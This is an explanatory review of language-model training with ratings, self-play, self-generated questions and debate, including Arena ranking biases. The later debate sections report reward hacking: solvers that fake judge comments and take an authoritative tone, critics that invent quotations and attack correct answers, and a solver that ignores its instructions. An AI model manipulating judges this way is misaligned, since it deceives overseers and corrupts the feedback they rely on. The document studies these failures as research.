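Removing a model or changing the mix of prompts can be harmless alone, but together they can distort the ranking. Singh and colleagues simulated four models on two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on one task and 20% on the other, and the prompts gradually shifted from the first task to the second. When D left halfway through, B's early wins still counted toward its rating, and B never met D on the task where B usually lost. The final ranking differed from the one produced when all four models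 stayed.

Since July 2025, Arena has given less weight to pairings that appear often, which corrects for uneven numbers of votes. This reweighting can't supply the votes that a retired model would have received on newer prompts. The simulation used invented win rates, so it doesn't show how large the error in the real ranking is.

### Near-copies in the pool

Many models on the site are close relatives, such as successive versions of one model. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tests whether one score per model can describe the votes between them. It starts from Luce's choice axiom, a probabilistic form of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The axiom holds that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is on offer. For votes between two answers, it implies that the models' scores determine the odds of every match.

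Two versions of a model tend to do well and badly on the same prompts. Much of the luck that affects a match between unrelated models therefore cancels out, and the better version should win more consistently than the scores predict. Bakshi and colleagues measured this with a multiplier $k$:

$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = k\,(s_A - s_B).$$

They set $k$ to 1 for unrelated models and estimated it for three kinds of relative, using 1.8 million votes from 2023 and 2024.

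| Pair of models | $k$ | Actual win rate where the scores predict 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 76% |
| Different sizes in one generation | 1.26 | 74% |
| Other models from the same developer | 1.12 | 72% |

These figures leave out ties, which are more common between relatives. Counting a tie as half a win, as Arena does, reduces the multipliers to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. A smaller set of votes from 2025 also gave multipliers above 1, though with more uncertainty. When Bakshi and colleagues tested ordinary Bradley-Terry scores on held-out votes, the predicted log-odds between relatives were about 9% too close to even, so a predicted win rate of 60% should have been about 61%.

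The multiplier makes a win more or less likely without changing which model is the favourite, so it can't create a strategic cycle. Bakshi and colleagues also tried statistical models of the votes that can represent cycles, but these predicted new votes hardly any better. Cycles between whole models on Arena therefore appear to be weak, even if there are cycles between individual answers.

Correcting for related models barely changed the ranking. The average model moved by 2.2 Elo points and none moved by more than 8, because about 89% of votes were between unrelated models. A developer tuning a model to climb the ranking would gain little from this distortion, since the model's rank depends mainly on how it performs against other companies' models.

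The distortion matters more to a developer deciding whether a new version is better than the old one. The two versions' Arena scores understate how often the better one would win a direct comparison. In simulations, about 260 votes comparing the two directly were enough to estimate that win rate to within 3 percentage points. When the votes compared them with other models instead, an error of 2.5 points remained no matter how many votes the researchers added.

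Arena voters see only two answers at a time, so their votes can't show what happens when a near-copy of one option is added. Bakshi and colleagues tested this with four AI judges choosing among three answers. When the third answer came from a close relative of model A instead of an unrelated model, the odds of judges choosing the other unrelated model over A rose by about 10%, so the relative took votes mostly from A. Comparing choices within the same prompt reduced the effect to about 3%, which could be chance. Much of the 10% may arise because related models do well on the same prompts.

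Reward models use the same Bradley-Terry formula, often to compare two answers from the same model. Bakshi and colleagues suspect that reward models make a similar error, but their evidence is mixed. When people chose between summaries, pairs from the same model had a multiplier of 1.17, though the effect was unclear in the training portion of the data alone.

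## Language models trained against rated opponents, in games and on questions they set

*Elo-Evolve* (Zhao, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) uses ratings during training to choose which opponent a model faces next, whereas Chatbot Arena rates models that have finished training. The learner, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, writes a group of answers to a user's request, and an AI judge, Qwen3-14B, compares each one with an opponent's answer to the same request. An answer gets a reward of 1 if the judge prefers it and 0 otherwise, and the learner trains on these rewards with GRPO.

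### Choosing opponents by rating

The pool contains three models that never change. Zhao and colleagues gave them starting ratings based on estimated ability: 1,400 for Qwen2.5-14B, 1,700 for Qwen2.5-32B and 2,000 for Qwen3-8B. The learner starts at 1,350, and its rating rises and falls by the usual Elo rule. The learner $\pi$ meets opponent $M_k$ with probability

$$p(M_k \mid \pi) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{|R(\pi) - R(M_k)|}{T}\right),$$

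where $R$ is the rating and $T$, called the temperature, sets how strongly the formula favours close opponents. At the start of training it gives these shares:

| Temperature | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | nearly 100% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 200 | 78.6% | 17.5% | 3.9% |
| 2,000 | 38.4% | 33.1% | 28.5% |

In Elo-Evolve, with a temperature of 200, a learner whose rating reaches 2,000 faces Qwen3-8B in 78.6% of comparisons and Qwen2.5-14B in 3.9%. Its opponents' initial ratings were guesses, whereas DeepMind chose AlphaStar's opponents by measured win rates.

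The researchers got the best results with the middle of the three temperatures. At 2,000, which makes the choice nearly random, the model did consistently worse. At 20, it reached the highest rating, 2,400. But late in training its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 fell from 50.8% to 43.6%, so a high rating within the training pool did not guarantee a good score outside it.

The main comparison, after 500 training steps, includes three models that each faced a single opponent throughout and one trained on separate scores from a reward model.

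| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Corrected for length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.4% | 33.6% | 7.84 |
| Separate scores | 49.0% | 37.4% | 7.79 |
| Against Qwen2.5-14B | 48.2% | 35.8% | 7.99 |
| Against Qwen2.5-32B | 51.2% | 35.6% | 7.89 |
| Against Qwen3-8B | 46.5% | 34.3% | 7.86 |
| Opponents chosen by rating | 51.2% | 38.0% | 7.82 |

The length-corrected win rates don't support the clear order that Zhao and colleagues see in their results, with training on separate scores worst, training against a fixed opponent better and training against rated opponents best. On that measure, training on separate scores did better than training against any of the three fixed opponents and came within 0.6 points of the full method. The separate scores also came from a different model than the judge, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a relative reward.

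### Length, a weak opponent and a late decline

Choosing opponents by rating raised the raw win rate by 17.8 points but the length-corrected win rate by only 4.4, so much of the raw gain probably came from longer answers. Zhao and colleagues had tried to prevent this by giving a reward of 0 to any answer more than 300 words longer than the opponent's, regardless of the judge's verdict. The learner can still benefit from writing up to 300 extra words, and the length limit depends on the opponent, so a 600-word answer can win against a 400-word one but gets 0 against a 200-word one.

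The researchers also trained the learner against the much weaker Qwen2.5-1.5B. The learner's raw win rate stayed between 37% and 40%, well below the rates in runs against stronger opponents in the same set-up. But its length-corrected win rates at steps 100 and 300, 37.2% and 37.5%, were the highest of any run, before falling to 35.7% by step 500. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a weak opponent encourages clearer and more confident answers. A simpler possibility is that the small model wrote short answers, so the 300-word rule kept the learner's answers short too.

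The learner may also have changed less because it won too easily. If it wins 95% of comparisons, all eight answers in a group win 66% of the time, and the model learns nothing from such a group under GRPO. A model that learns less from the judge also picks up less of the judge's preference for long answers. Comparing the answer lengths in each run would help separate these explanations.

The MT-Bench score of the model with rated opponents fell from 8.04 at step 300 to 7.82 at step 500. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its main opponent at that stage, Qwen3-8B, which they say had deteriorated from 8.15 to 7.86. But Qwen3-8B could not have deteriorated, because it was not being trained and they had stored all its answers in advance. In their results, those are the scores of the learner that trained only against Qwen3-8B. They give the same explanation for the late fall at a temperature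 of 20. Too much training is a more plausible cause, since MT-Bench scores also fell between steps 300 and 500 in most of the other runs, including the one with separate scores.

Another weakness was the judge, which Zhao and colleagues tested on creative writing that experts had rated from 1 to 5. It picked the better of two pieces 55% of the time when their ratings differed by one point, 64% when they differed by three, and 56% when they differed by four. When it scored each piece separately, its scores were almost unrelated to the experts' ratings. Comparisons were therefore the better signal, but for this kind of writing they were not much better than chance.

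### Random, equal and strong opponents

Games with fixed rules can be scored without a judge. In *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025) used six such games, including Connect Four, Nim and Liar's Dice, to test which opponents a language model learns most from. The model, Qwen2-7B, played 1,000 games of each against a random player, itself, or a search program. The researchers adjusted the search program's strength by changing how many continuations it could simulate before each move.

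They then estimated the value of each move in each position from how often the player who made it went on to win. Moves that won more than half the time counted as good. The model first learned to imitate the good moves, then to prefer them to the bad ones.

Self-play improved the model the most, raising its average win rate against four test opponents from 32.2% to 50.1% and its win rate against GPT-4 from 28.4% to 54.8%. Training against stronger versions of the search program helped less than training against weaker ones. Before training, the model had won 35% of its games against the weakest version and 5% against the strongest.

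Zhang and colleagues give two reasons why models learn little from lopsided games. The stronger player keeps winning in the same few ways, so the games contain fewer different moves. The weaker player also has few successful moves to learn from. With this method, even a sound move counts as bad if the model usually goes on to lose.

To test whether the amount of data was the problem, the researchers copied moves from games against the weakest search program until there were as many as in self-play, but performance fell. When they also matched the numbers of good and bad moves, it fell by another 3%. Copies add no new positions, so the results suggest that variety matters more than quantity or balance.

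An evenly matched opponent is not always a good one to train against. The untrained model won 57% of its games against the random player, close to the 50% of self-play, but it learned less from them than from self-play. A random player punishes few mistakes, so the results of its games may be poor evidence of which moves are good.

Self-play did not make the model a strong player. It won only 10.6% of its games against the strongest search program. Most of those wins came in a simple form of poker, and none came in Connect Four or Nim. In a separate experiment, training the model to imitate the good moves from games between two search programs also raised its win rate, unless the programs were far stronger than the model.

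### From games to mathematics

Zhang and colleagues found no effect on general knowledge, with the model's MMLU score going from 70.5% to 70.7%. But Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *SPIRAL* that self-play in games can improve reasoning in other subjects. Their model writes out its reasoning before each move and plays both sides of tic-tac-toe, a three-card poker game called Kuhn Poker, and a negotiation game. The winner earns 1 and the loser −1. They tested the model on eight benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, and compared it with a control trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model.

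| Model | Before training | Imitating a larger model's games | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The gains of 8 to 10.5 points all came from base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The two models already trained to follow instructions or reason gained 2.0 and 1.4 points. Training on Kuhn Poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4, nearly as much as training on all three games. Kuhn Poker has three cards and contains very little mathematics, so these results suggest that self-play mainly taught the base models to use abilities they already had, such as working through a problem in steps.

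Liu and colleagues also trained models against opponents that did not learn. Training collapsed against a random player. When the learner trained against fixed language models, its benchmark scores improved at first, then levelled off below those from self-play. Liu and colleagues argue that the learner had begun to exploit its fixed opponent. They base this on its win rate against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, which rose from 0% to 62.5%, while the self-play model kept winning 51% to 52% of games against a copy of itself from 16 steps earlier.

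The higher benchmark scores are better evidence for self-play than these win rates, which don't support the argument by themselves. A learner that was genuinely improving would also win more often against a fixed opponent. A model would win about half its games against an earlier copy if it had learned nothing or was slowly cycling through the same strategies.

SPIRAL also had to change how it calculated advantages for self-play. It keeps a running average of results for each game and each side, and measures each new result against that average. In tic-tac-toe, the player who moves first wins more often, but the average result over both players is always zero. A baseline of zero would therefore make an average game look like a success for the first player and a failure for the second.

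Without the separate averages, the reasoning the model wrote before its moves shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. With them, the score rose from 40% to 47%. The shared baseline cancels out on average, as GRPO's group mean does, but it made the estimates noisier, and Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to that noise.

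### More games, and a larger teacher

SPIRAL used only three games. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write 26 more, for a total of 29 families of games. Fixed code assigned the rewards, so a badly written game could not change how scoring worked. A second language model also programmed each game from the same description, and the researchers rejected the game if the two versions ever gave different results. Changes to the rules, board size and notation produced 336 variants in all.

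The model first imitated the reasoning and moves of Qwen3-32B, a larger model that had played the games against itself, and then improved through its own self-play. For comparison, the researchers trained other models to imitate the same teacher, with the same amount of text, on either SPIRAL's three games or ordinary logic, spatial and mathematics problems. The table gives average scores on 13 benchmarks.

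| Model | Before training | Imitation: other problems | Imitation: 3 games | Imitation: 29 families | 29 families, then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

Imitating the larger model produced most of the improvement, adding 4.8 to 17 points. Self-play, the only stage with a relative reward, added 0.3 to 2.8 points. Even that gain may be slightly overstated, because the self-play figures apparently come from each run's best checkpoint, while the imitation figures come from the last one.

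The control with ordinary problems shows that games were a good source of training material for three of the four models, but not the only one. The fourth, Mistral-Nemo, learned much more from ordinary problems than from games. In another control, Li, Zhang and colleagues kept the teacher's moves but deleted its reasoning. Training on the moves alone lowered Qwen3-4B-Base's score to 28.8, far below its score before training, so the benefit came from the teacher's written reasoning, not its moves.

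The number of game families limited the gains. With the number of recorded games held constant, models that imitated games from four families averaged 59.1, and models that imitated games from 23 families averaged 63.5. Adding more recordings from the same 29 families helped little beyond the first 1,000 recordings. This test covered only the imitation stage, so it doesn't show that self-play improves with more game families.

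More variants also made self-play harder to run, because SPIRAL's running averages need many plays of each game and each variant might be played only a few times in a training run. With those averages, self-play on the larger collection improved two models and slightly worsened the other two. Li, Zhang and colleagues replaced the averages with a baseline that combines recent results from the same game with a prediction based on similar games, which produced the gains in the table.

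### Models that set their own questions

A model can also produce more training material by writing questions for itself. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model sets programming tasks and tries to solve them. It uses programming because a computer can check both the tasks and the answers. R-Zero, introduced the same year, uses mathematics questions in ordinary language, without such a check.

R-Zero starts with two copies of a model, one to set questions and one to answer them, as Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, describe. The two take turns learning. While the question-setter trains, the answerer stays frozen and answers each question $K$ times. If the most common answer appears $m$ times, the answerer's agreement with itself is $s = m/K$, and the question earns

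$$R = \min(s,\, 1-s),$$

minus a penalty if its wording resembles other questions in the same batch. A question on which nine out of ten answers agree earns 0.1, and one on which five agree earns the maximum of 0.5. The idea is to find questions that are hard for the answerer but not impossible. However, a badly worded question with two possible readings can also split the answers evenly and earn the maximum.

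The answerer then trains on questions of medium difficulty, treating its own most common answer to each question as correct. Suppose the right answer is 14, but six of the answerer's ten answers are 12. Each 12 earns 1 and each 14 earns 0. The score itself depends on the answerer's other answers to the question, unlike in GRPO with a program that checks answers.

### Repeated questions

R-Zero improves a model for a few rounds, then stops improving it or makes it worse. In tests by Li, He and colleagues, it raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6 to 49.1 by the third round, but the average had fallen to 42.9 by the fifth. The 8-billion-parameter version peaked at 54.7 and then fell to 53.1.

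GPT-4o judged that 71% of new questions were equivalent to one from an earlier round, and this share later rose to 84%, even though the questions looked varied within each batch and the penalty for similar wording kept falling. The penalty couldn't detect these repeats because it covered only the current batch. It also compared wording, so a puzzle about chickens and rabbits could return as one about cars and wheels.

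R-Diverse deals with both problems. It stores earlier questions and penalises new ones that resemble them. Another model turns each question into a short program, and R-Diverse measures how similar the programs are, so that it compares how questions are solved instead of how they are worded. It also makes old questions 30% of the answerer's training data.

With these changes, Qwen3-4B-Base kept improving for all five rounds and reached 52.6, and the 8-billion-parameter model reached 56.5. The share of repeated questions fell only from 59% to 53%. Removing all the stored questions lowered the smaller model's score by 3.0 points, and going back to comparing wording instead of programs lowered it by 2.1.

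Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, found that R-Zero's question-setter loses most of its variety between the first and second rounds, although measures of repeated wording hardly changed. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the answerer's average agreement with itself rose from 0.50 to 0.86, so most questions had become too easy to earn the question-setter a reward. The loss of variety therefore didn't happen simply because the question-setter had found a formula that earned high rewards.

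Their remedy blocks a random 15% or 25% of the words and word fragments the question-setter can use, and changes the selection with every batch. The question-setter can't settle on a fixed phrase, because part of it may be blocked in the next batch. The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests after five rounds, over three runs.

| Share of vocabulary blocked | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
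| Before training | 30.1 | 38.9 |
| None (R-Zero) | 38.3 | 39.4 |
| 15% | 39.3 | 41.1 |
| 25% | 36.5 | 43.8 |

The larger model gained 4.4 points over ordinary R-Zero, which had barely improved it. The smaller model gained 1 point with the milder setting and lost 1.8 with the stronger one. Dineen and colleagues suggest that a larger model can more easily find other ways to write a sensible question.

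They also tested the questions outside the loop by training a fresh 4-billion-parameter model on the final questions from the 8-billion-parameter runs, keeping only those whose answers GPT-5-mini confirmed. The model scored 41.3 when trained on questions from the run with blocked words and 38.2 when trained on R-Zero's questions. So more varied questions still helped after wrong answers were filtered out.

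### Strategic cycles, lost variety or weak checks

Li, He and colleagues call the return of old questions "cross-iteration mode cycling", but it may not be a strategic cycle. In a strategic cycle, learning the new questions makes the answerer worse at the old ones, so the question-setter can benefit by going back to them. If the answerer can still solve the old questions, repeating them only wastes training.

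The results for R-Diverse allow a test of this. The researchers took 200 questions from each round, got reference answers from GPT-4o, and gave the questions to answerers from every stage of training.

| Questions from | Before training | After round 1 | After round 3 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 47.5% | 55.0% | 58.5% | 60.5% |
| Round 3 | 46.5% | 47.5% | 51.5% | 56.5% |
| Round 5 | 39.0% | 41.0% | 43.0% | 50.5% |

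R-Diverse's final answerer did better on the oldest questions than any of the earlier answerers shown, and later questions were harder for nearly all the answerers. This is steady progress with no sign of a cycle. But R-Diverse trains on old questions partly to prevent forgetting, and its score dropped by 1.4 points without them. Forgetting may therefore have contributed to R-Zero's decline, and testing R-Zero's answerers on old questions in the same way would show how much.

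Lost variety doesn't explain everything either. Dineen and colleagues found that the answers used in training became less accurate in every version they tested, falling from 56–81% correct in the first round to about 32–39% in the last. Blocking words did not prevent this and lowered accuracy slightly further. When answers to a question differ, R-Zero cannot distinguish a hard question from one that makes no sense.

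A direct contest between question-setter and answerer has the same weakness. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) at Meta had one model play both roles. A reward model scored the answers, and the question-setter earned more when the answers scored badly. In some runs the exchange degenerated into nonsense. With one reward model, the answerer learned to reply to most requests in Python code, whether or not that helped, because such replies scored well. An absolute reward from the same reward model could also have led to this judge hacking.

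Kuba and colleagues fixed the problem by giving both roles an extra reward for clear requests and useful answers, as scored by the original model. This meant the game was no longer zero-sum, and they report that training could continue more or less indefinitely. With a different reward model, the final win rates against the original model were 40.1% without the extra reward and 40.6% with it, compared with 40.9% for ordinary training on an existing dataset.

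Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, separated the choice of questions from the reward for answers. Their model wrote short Python programs and then tried to predict their output. In some runs, a filter admitted only programs that ran successfully and gave the same output on two runs. The answerer earned a reward either for predicting the true output or, as in R-Zero, for agreeing with its other answers. In the agreement runs shown below, the question-setter's reward also depended on the output it had claimed for its program, not the true one. The researchers repeated the experiment in a small artificial language whose programs always return a single, predictable whole number.

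| Reward | Filter | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the small language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 14% | 53% |
| True output | Yes | 71% | 61% |
| Agreement | Yes | 67% | 60% |
| True output | No | 0.2% | 50% |
| Agreement | No | 0.7% | 18% |

Rewarding agreement worked nearly as well as rewarding correct answers when the filter was used, but without it the models trained on agreement learned to give the same wrong answer every time. In Python, agreement approached 100% within about 200 steps while accuracy fell almost to zero. Once the answers all agreed, none had an advantage over the others, so training stopped changing the model, whereas in a strategic cycle the policy would have kept changing.

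Rewarding the true output did not stop accuracy from falling in the unfiltered Python training runs, because the question-setter wrote programs whose output varied between executions. In the small language, where a program always gives the same output, the same reward kept accuracy close to its starting level.

Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering questions matters more than the choice of reward. But their filter runs each program, which is itself an outside check. When they let through 5% of the programs that failed it, the gap between agreement and accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, although test accuracy didn't collapse until they let through 40%. R-Zero's mathematics questions can't be run, so R-Zero has to use the answerer's agreement with itself both to select questions and to reward answers.

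## Debate: rewarding a model for convincing a judge against an opponent

Debate is a proposed way to train models on tasks such as writing essays or research plans, which a computer can't check the way it can check a program by running it. Two copies of a model argue in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, and each copy is rewarded for convincing the judge. The judge may not know the right answer, but each debater has a reason to point out the other's mistakes.

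### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe the simplest version as a game with four steps.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the debate and picks the winner.

The game is zero-sum, and the debaters learn it by self-play. A trained model can stop after step 2, once it has given its answer, because users only need the answer.

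The proposal depends on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues hope that, if this is true, both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium. They say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds for a given judge and kind of question.

One of their examples shows how a weak judge could catch a lie. Suppose the question is how many primes there are up to 1,000, and the judge can add and can check whether a single number is prime. The right answer is 168, with 95 primes up to 500 and 73 above. A debater who claims 170 must also say how many are in each half, and at least one of those counts must be wrong. The opponent points to a half with a wrong count, the liar has to split that half in two, and so on. After about ten steps they disagree about one number, which the judge can check.

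Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Their judge can do only a polynomial amount of work, meaning work that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If both debaters play perfectly, this judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. With a single adviser who offers a proof to check, the same judge could settle only the problems in NP, which most researchers believe is much smaller.

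The proof requires both sides to play well. If the opponent can't tell which half of the count is wrong, the liar may win. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory showing that self-play would settle on good play, and they described how it could cycle. In that cycle, both debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again.

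"AI Safety via Debate" reports one machine learning experiment, which used pictures of handwritten digits. Two players saw each picture, and one named the correct digit while the other named a wrong one. They then took turns revealing pixels to a judge that could not see the rest. With six pixels picked at random, the judge recognised 59.4% of the digits. When the players picked the six pixels, it sided with the honest player 88.9% of the time. The players were search programs that did no learning, so the experiment did not test the effects of training models through debate.

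It also gave an early measurement of how much the order of play matters. The table shows how often the honest player won with four pixels.

| Honest player moves | Liar can change its claim | Liar must commit to one digit |
|---|---|---|
| First | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| Second | 68.4% | 86.7% |

The second player also moves last, so it can choose its final pixel based on everything the judge has already seen. Forcing the liar to commit reduced this advantage from 17 points to 3. For debates in words, Irving and colleagues suggested having both sides speak at the same time, or holding each debate twice with the order reversed.

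### Debaters and lone persuaders

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, were the first to show that training language models to debate could make a judge more accurate. Their debaters, copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, read a short story and argued for opposite answers to a question about it. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. Each debater's reward was the judge's confidence in that debater's answer, so training didn't use the correct answers.

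For comparison, another model was trained to argue for an assigned answer with no opponent. This training raised the share of its answers that the judge accepted from 36% to about half, but did not make the judge more accurate. Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points.

The two kinds of training also taught different habits. The trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than it had before self-play, while the persuader quoted less and mostly repeated itself. When Arnesen and colleagues tried a second judge, GPT-4o, the debaters' win rates had a correlation of 0.98 with those from the first judge, compared with 0.51 for the persuaders. Part of what the persuaders learned may therefore have worked only on the judge they trained with.

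Rebuttal, the mechanism in the 2018 proposal, seems to have contributed little.

| What the judge read | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One persuader | 68% |
| A persuader for each answer, judged separately | 72% |
| A persuader for each answer, judged together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of the gain came from seeing the case for both answers. The two sides could respond to each other only in the last row, and single-round debates, which allowed no replies, produced equally accurate verdicts. The judge couldn't read the story, so it depended on the debaters for evidence. These results therefore don't show whether debate helps a judge who can see all the material but can't easily tell whether it is correct.

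### Training with a judge alone

Mathematics provides that test because the judge can read the whole solution. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind paper from August, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style problems. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model's verdicts supply the reward. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the problems itself and stayed fixed during training. It voted eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour.

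When the solver trained with the judge alone, its reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The judge's verdicts also became less closely related to the truth. The solver had learned to use an authoritative tone, declare problems flawed, and insert comments written as if by the judge or an opponent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

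Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a similar gap between reward and accuracy in a simpler experiment. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered grade-school mathematics questions and judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to prefer answers it had accepted over answers it had rejected. Zhou calls this self-play, although there was no opposing debater. The model had to answer without first reasoning at length, which kept its accuracy low. Training raised the share of its answers that it accepted from 72% to 94%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

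The new errors also fooled judges that were not used in training. A panel of three models from different developers, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, passed 55% of the wrong answers after the first round of training, up from 44% before it. The judges thus shared blind spots, as copies of a Go program do. When Zhou kept the training method but preferred answers that were actually correct, the judge's acceptance rate did not diverge from the true accuracy. The divergence therefore came from the judge's mistakes, not from training on pairs of answers.

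The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the model's accuracy can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong. It can reach 80 percentage points for a model with 20% accuracy, but only 16 for a model with 84% accuracy. Zhou found a gap of about 9 points when the model was allowed to reason and its accuracy was 84%.

Zhou's remedy is to make the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's. A judge told only to recompute the answer accepted 72% of the wrong answers, but one that had to write its answer down first accepted only 1%. Used as a training reward, a similar check in which the judge solved the problem without seeing the model's answer prevented the inflation entirely. But the judge could solve 93% of these questions. On programming problems, writing its own solution first made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge worse, because most of its solutions were wrong.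 DeepMind's judge would have the same difficulty with the third of its problems that it can't solve, which are the kind debate is meant for.

### Adding a critic

In DeepMind's debate training, the same Gemini model played both solver and critic. The solver wrote a solution, the critic read it and wrote a short critique, and the judge then read both. If six of the judge's eight votes went to the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

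| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| The true answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy then stayed near its peak and the judge's verdicts remained about as reliable as before. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, so can't stop training there.

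The gain of 2 points is less certain than the difference in the curves. It comes from three runs with the judge alone and four with debate, and there was only one run with the true answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. Debate training also used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Slower learning may explain some of the delay before the solver exploits the judge.

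In a preliminary experiment, Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions to the same problem and rewarded the solver for the one the judge preferred. The solver learned to exploit this judge even faster than it exploited a judge that saw only one solution. Both this experiment and the debate used a relative reward, but only the debate gave a model an incentive to tell the judge what was wrong with a solution.

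The researchers also looked for strategic cycles by pairing solvers and critics from slightly different stages of training. The solver improved against a fixed critic until about 40% of the way through training, and the critic improved against a fixed solver until about 25%. After that the results were fairly stable, with no clear cycling. However, the paired models were at most 5% of training apart, so the test could miss a slow return to a much older strategy.

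The reward also overrode instructions in the prompt. In one experiment, Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers, but during training it learned to ignore that instruction and solve the problems, reaching nearly the usual accuracy. The reward made the critic less honest too. Its standard prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and it often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded anything.

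### How critics win without being right

DeepMind's result depended on limiting the length of the critic's critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem, apparently because the judge favoured long answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. The team therefore capped critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised the critic for going over, but did not limit the length of its private reasoning.

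Even under the cap, the critic used bold type and capital letters and called mistakes catastrophic and irrefutable. It also found real gaps in the solutions. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem.

Kenton and colleagues compare their work with a smaller experiment from July 2026 in which the critic gained more control over the verdicts. The debaters were copies of a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, and the main judge was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The problems were easier than DeepMind's, and each method was run only once. In the shorter version of the debate, the critic spoke once. In the longer version, the solver replied to the critique and then the critic spoke again.

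The solutions improved in every run. With the Llama judge, both versions of debate produced better solutions than training with the judge alone, though not as good as training on true answers. But the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, general terms, such as saying it fell short of a complete proof. In the longer version, it often agreed with the solution at first, then called it incorrect in its final turn. A stronger judge, the same Qwen3 model that the debaters started from, also came to reject correct solutions, but more slowly.

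The critic's reward explains the harshness. Suppose a solution is right and the judge would accept it in 90% of votes if the critic agreed. An honest critic then gets a reward of 0.1, but a critic whose unfair attack cuts acceptance to 60% gets 0.4. The critic can get a high reward honestly only when the solution is wrong, which happens less often as the solver improves. When the solver is right three times out of four, most of the critic's training consists of attacking correct answers.

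The critic reverses its position because it has the last word. The judge votes only after the final turn, so the critic loses nothing by agreeing at first, and the solver has no objection to answer. When the critic does attack, the solver can no longer reply. The second player in the 2018 pixel game had the same advantage, since it could also adapt the last move to everything before it.

DeepMind also tested letting the solver reply to the critique, so that the solver rather than the critic had the last turn. With the weakened judge, this kept the verdicts more reliable and raised the solver's accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge and a single critique. But the solver also began using capital letters and accusations in its replies. With the normal judge, the extra turn did not help in preliminary runs.

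### Why solutions can improve while verdicts get worse

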